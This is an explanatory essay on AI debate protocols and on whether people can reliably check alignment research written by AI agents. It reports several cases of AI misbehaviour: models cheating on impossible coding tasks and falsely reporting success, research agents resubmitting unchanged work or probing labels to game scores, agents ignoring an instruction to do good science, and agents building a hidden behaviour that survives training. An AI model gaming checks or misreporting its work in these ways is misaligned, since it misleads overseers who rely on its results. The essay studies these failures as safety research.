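Suppose A claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. A says the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. B knows that one of these statements is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But B can't tell which one, so it has to guess which half to dispute. After about 1,000 rounds of halving, only one possible factor is left. The judge tries it, finds that it doesn't divide the number, and wrongly sides with A.

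In this case B could ask the judge to run one of the quick tests, but most disputes can't be settled that way. The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting every long argument in which nobody has found a flaw, because many correct arguments would look the same.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, still breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to pick out a false one. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low. In the example, B could express a tiny doubt about every part of the range, so that the doubts together matched its belief that a factor existed somewhere. A couldn't show that any of these doubts was misplaced, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

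An honest debater can provably win this game with about as much computation as its opponent uses, if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Many long arguments may not be stable. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be right, a 0.1% doubt about each step reduces confidence in the conclusion to about 37%.

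## AI-written safety research, where checks are weakest

AI developers increasingly want AI systems to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The results would help developers decide whether their next system is safe to release. Validators have little evidence for judging this research, because it has to be new, its most important claims have no proof or quick test, and few past cases have a known outcome.

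### Why the field wants new ideas and may learn of mistakes too late

Existing alignment methods may stop working on systems that outperform people. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can reliably test these methods only on models whose misbehaviour people can still recognise. There may also be little time to find better methods. Carlsmith expects AI to speed up research on making systems more capable, and worries that human safety researchers are too slow and too few to keep up.

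In most fields, people find mistakes by acting on an idea and seeing what happens. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905, and the delay did little harm. But if developers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it, and the damage could be too great for them to try again.

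### An argument that needs no sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written safety research could persuade developers to release a dangerous system even if no AI is trying to undermine the work. They imagine a series of AI agents in which people and many copies of one agent do the research needed to judge the next. The danger is that the next agent might be scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

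The goal of the research is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. Developers need this estimate to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If it correctly shows a high risk, they know not to release the agent. The danger is that it wrongly shows a low risk.

Producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can easily tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though the exact criteria are difficult to define. It is far harder to decide what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one, and experts may share the same wrong intuition.

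Much of this difficulty comes from having to use proxies for alignment. Researchers can't safely give an agent the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would, so they use indirect measures, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, and experiments on models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these measures reveal about the agent. An agent could pass an honesty test because it is honest or because it recognises the test.

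The mistakes that survive review will mostly be ones that reviewers are bad at noticing. Suppose 100 flawed papers include 80 with obvious flaws, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and 20 with subtle flaws, which they catch 10% of the time. Of the 22 papers that get through, 18 have subtle flaws. If training on reviewers' verdicts teaches an AI system to avoid obvious flaws, so that 80 of every 100 flawed papers have subtle flaws and only 20 have obvious ones, 73 will get through.

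AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later AI-written research might use arguments that people can't follow, and reviewers may have to read a lot of it quickly.

Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect these problems, but they don't measure whether AI-written safety research has more undetected errors than human research. They cite developers' reports from April 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of them, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. Models may therefore submit bad work when a task is too hard, though people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

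### Combining findings that share an assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if each paper reports its uncertainty correctly. Suppose five findings each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the assessment misleads developers only if all five are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If the findings all depend on one assumption and are right or wrong together, the chance is 10%, which is 10,000 times higher.

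A small overlap can be nearly as damaging. Suppose each finding's 10% chance of being wrong includes a 1% chance that a shared assumption is false, which would make all five findings wrong, and the rest comes from independent mistakes. The probability that all five are wrong is then about 1%. Another 95 findings that share the assumption couldn't reduce it below 1%, so an AI system that writes a hundred papers a week could make an assessment look far stronger than it is.

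Correlation can also make an assessment less likely to fail. If each finding rules out a different danger, the assessment fails when any finding is wrong. The chance of this is 41% if the errors are independent, but only 10% if the findings are all right or all wrong together. Developers therefore need to know how the conclusion depends on the findings and how the findings depend on each other.

Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique to interpret a network, but others may not show up when papers are compared in pairs. Suppose two coins are flipped, and finding A is wrong if the first lands heads, B is wrong if the second lands heads, and C is wrong if the two match. Any two of these errors are independent, but all three happen together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth we would expect if all three were independent.

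The connections between papers can also change. If an agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. Developers could simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an AI system chose those papers, the developers would have to trust its choice.

### Whether people can delegate the research

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can evaluate much safety research as they evaluate biology or physics. Experiments on a model's behaviour or internal activity support predictions that other experiments can test. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as arguments about how future systems might go wrong. People can judge these arguments only by thinking and arguing, and they often still disagree afterwards, as in philosophy. His plan is to automate the experimental work first, then use it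 to improve how people judge conceptual work, for example by running many experiments on AI debate.

A critic of Carlsmith objects that experiments also depend on concepts. In the critic's example, two methods of measuring how long certain chemical messengers in the brain take to be reabsorbed give different results, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the measurements wouldn't resolve the difference if one method measured something else, such as how quickly the chemicals leave the gap between cells. Carlsmith replies that biologists could test this explanation once someone proposed it.

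That seems right for biology, but safety researchers have fewer options. If someone suggests that an honesty test really measures whether a model can recognise honesty tests, researchers can disguise the test and try again. But they can't safely settle the question by giving a possibly dangerous system real power and seeing what it does.

Christiano thinks research is generally easier to check than to produce, and that whether delegating alignment research to AI makes the problem easier depends crucially on how well people can evaluate claims about alignment. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which proposes building AI that does alignment research, argues that choosing strategies because they look promising to reviewers also favours strategies that fool reviewers.

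Both points can be true. As with any other checker, much depends on how often reviewers accept unsound proposals, and neither side has a good measurement of that for alignment research.

Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is the reviewers' lack of understanding. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* describes a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert can't convince her that this is impossible. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to be in the client's position, not knowing what to ask for or how to interpret the answer. They also wouldn't notice that they had failed, so they couldn't improve by trying again.

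In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. Colleagues examine the model's internal activity, find no sign of deception and trust the answer. But the model is only predicting what text usually follows such a question, so its answer has nothing to do with whether the plan will work.

One reviewer, in comments published with the essay, objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, since otherwise someone who solved the alignment problem would be unable to convince other people. The reviewer thinks delegation could be somewhat useful if developers were very cautious, but doubts that they can tell whether an AI system's ability to explain familiar subjects will carry over to alignment.

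Wentworth recommends that people learn more about alignment before delegating it, and says that even partial understanding would help. So he and Christiano agree that better reviewers make delegation safer, and disagree mainly about how much current reviewers can achieve.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) also describes human judgement as the main bottleneck. AI is rapidly taking over technical work, but people still have to turn a vague worry into a precise question and decide whether the question captures the worry. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

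Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which AI researchers with no hidden objective make mistakes that nobody catches. Another defence of delegation leaves out this case. It holds that delegation can't make things much worse, because if developers have failed to align the AI researchers, more human research probably wouldn't have saved the situation, and if they have succeeded, the AI researchers will do better than people.

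### What happened when AI did the research

AI agents have done well on alignment problems that come with a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is called the performance gap recovered:

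(new accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

The new accuracy is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help, and the best accuracy is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a new accuracy of 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23 on a task on people's preferences between chatbot answers. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep the best result, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated.

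The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which were correct, so they didn't need the weak model. They worked out some correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets. One worked on mathematics and coding, and the other only on mathematics. They also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it made no clear difference. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, which supports Christiano's view for this problem. They expect such methods to become harder to understand and verify if developers reward research agents only for results.

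*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used stricter checks. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods for small models to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The agents never saw the test questions and had to describe each method before seeing its results. A monitor compared the description with the code. The researchers then tested the methods on a benchmark they had hidden from the agents, on larger models, and with Petri, a tool that simulates situations meant to provoke bad behaviour.

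For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The agents' methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems they addressed. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In two-thirds of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The true number could be higher, since the model that confirmed the cheating also powered the agents.

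This is good evidence that AI can reduce alignment problems that people already know how to measure. The study doesn't test whether the measurements capture what matters, which is the harder judgement in Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to open-ended research.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an attempt at AI-written safety research that went badly. The research organisation Arcadia Impact asked a team of Claude agents to collect evidence that Claude was influencing the opinions of AI safety researchers, and an AI judge scored the resulting blog post. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting the same text to exploit random variation in the scores. When the researchers told them to do good science instead, the agents still prioritised their original instruction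 to maximise the score.

A repeat with a different Claude model went much the same way. Both teams chose the same main piece of evidence, Claude's share of the changes made to a popular testing tool. Counting this as two independent findings would be the mistake that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The official test was so easy that their scores quickly reached the maximum and were no longer useful. The agents then wrote harder tests and used them to find a better method. However, their descriptions of the work became increasingly difficult to understand, which made the work hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in an AI-written measure would spread to all the research that relied on it.

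Agents don't always try to maximize their score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which the researchers read all the agents' code and found no significant cheating. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. This is encouraging, though some collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too early.

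*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that passing an automated review doesn't establish that a research claim is valid. It recommends testing claims against evidence the agents can't control, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmark.

### What each remedy costs in novelty

The most cautious remedy is to rely only on results that people can check, such as a training method that passes tests written by people. Under this rule, AI can still invent new methods, but developers can't rely on its ideas about what to test. Even the methods may not be very new, since 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy in Chen and colleagues' study took the same basic approach.

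Developers can ask for more variety. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41. In the Petri tests, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Novel methods are therefore worth trying where a good test can catch their failures. But people still have to show that a system that passes the tests is safe, and they can't rely on harder tests like the ones Arcadia's agents wrote until someone has checked those tests.

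Developers could accept more novel work from AI systems if they trained them on tasks that can be checked and could trust the skill to carry over to tasks that can't. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. In principle, this approach gives up the least novelty, but the evidence for it is weakest for ideas least like the training tasks. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, learning to predict their results may not help the model design better ones. Researchers could try the approach on completed projects that the model hasn't seen, since they already know how those turned out.

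Better oversight, such as debate, would help people judge ideas they couldn't assess alone, usually by dividing a large question into smaller ones. It would exclude ideas that don't divide into questions people can answer. Experts could also disagree about the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a new system. Existing methods have no satisfactory way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

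To make the recombination easier, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI system could condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to read. The studies' score would depend on how well a second system could predict the original conclusions from them. But this score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, so the new studies would preserve any mistake that the original papers shared, and they might leave out the odd result that could have exposed it.

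Relying only on checkable results seems the best choice at present for reducing known problems, because it has already produced useful methods. When developers are deciding whether to release a much more capable system, the same rule may leave them with a risk estimate that is calibrated but too high to justify release. If they can't rule out a 1% chance that all their evidence shares a false assumption that invalidates it, they can't honestly claim a risk of 0.001%. New ideas about what to measure might reduce that 1%, but under this rule developers can't use such ideas from an AI system until people can judge them.
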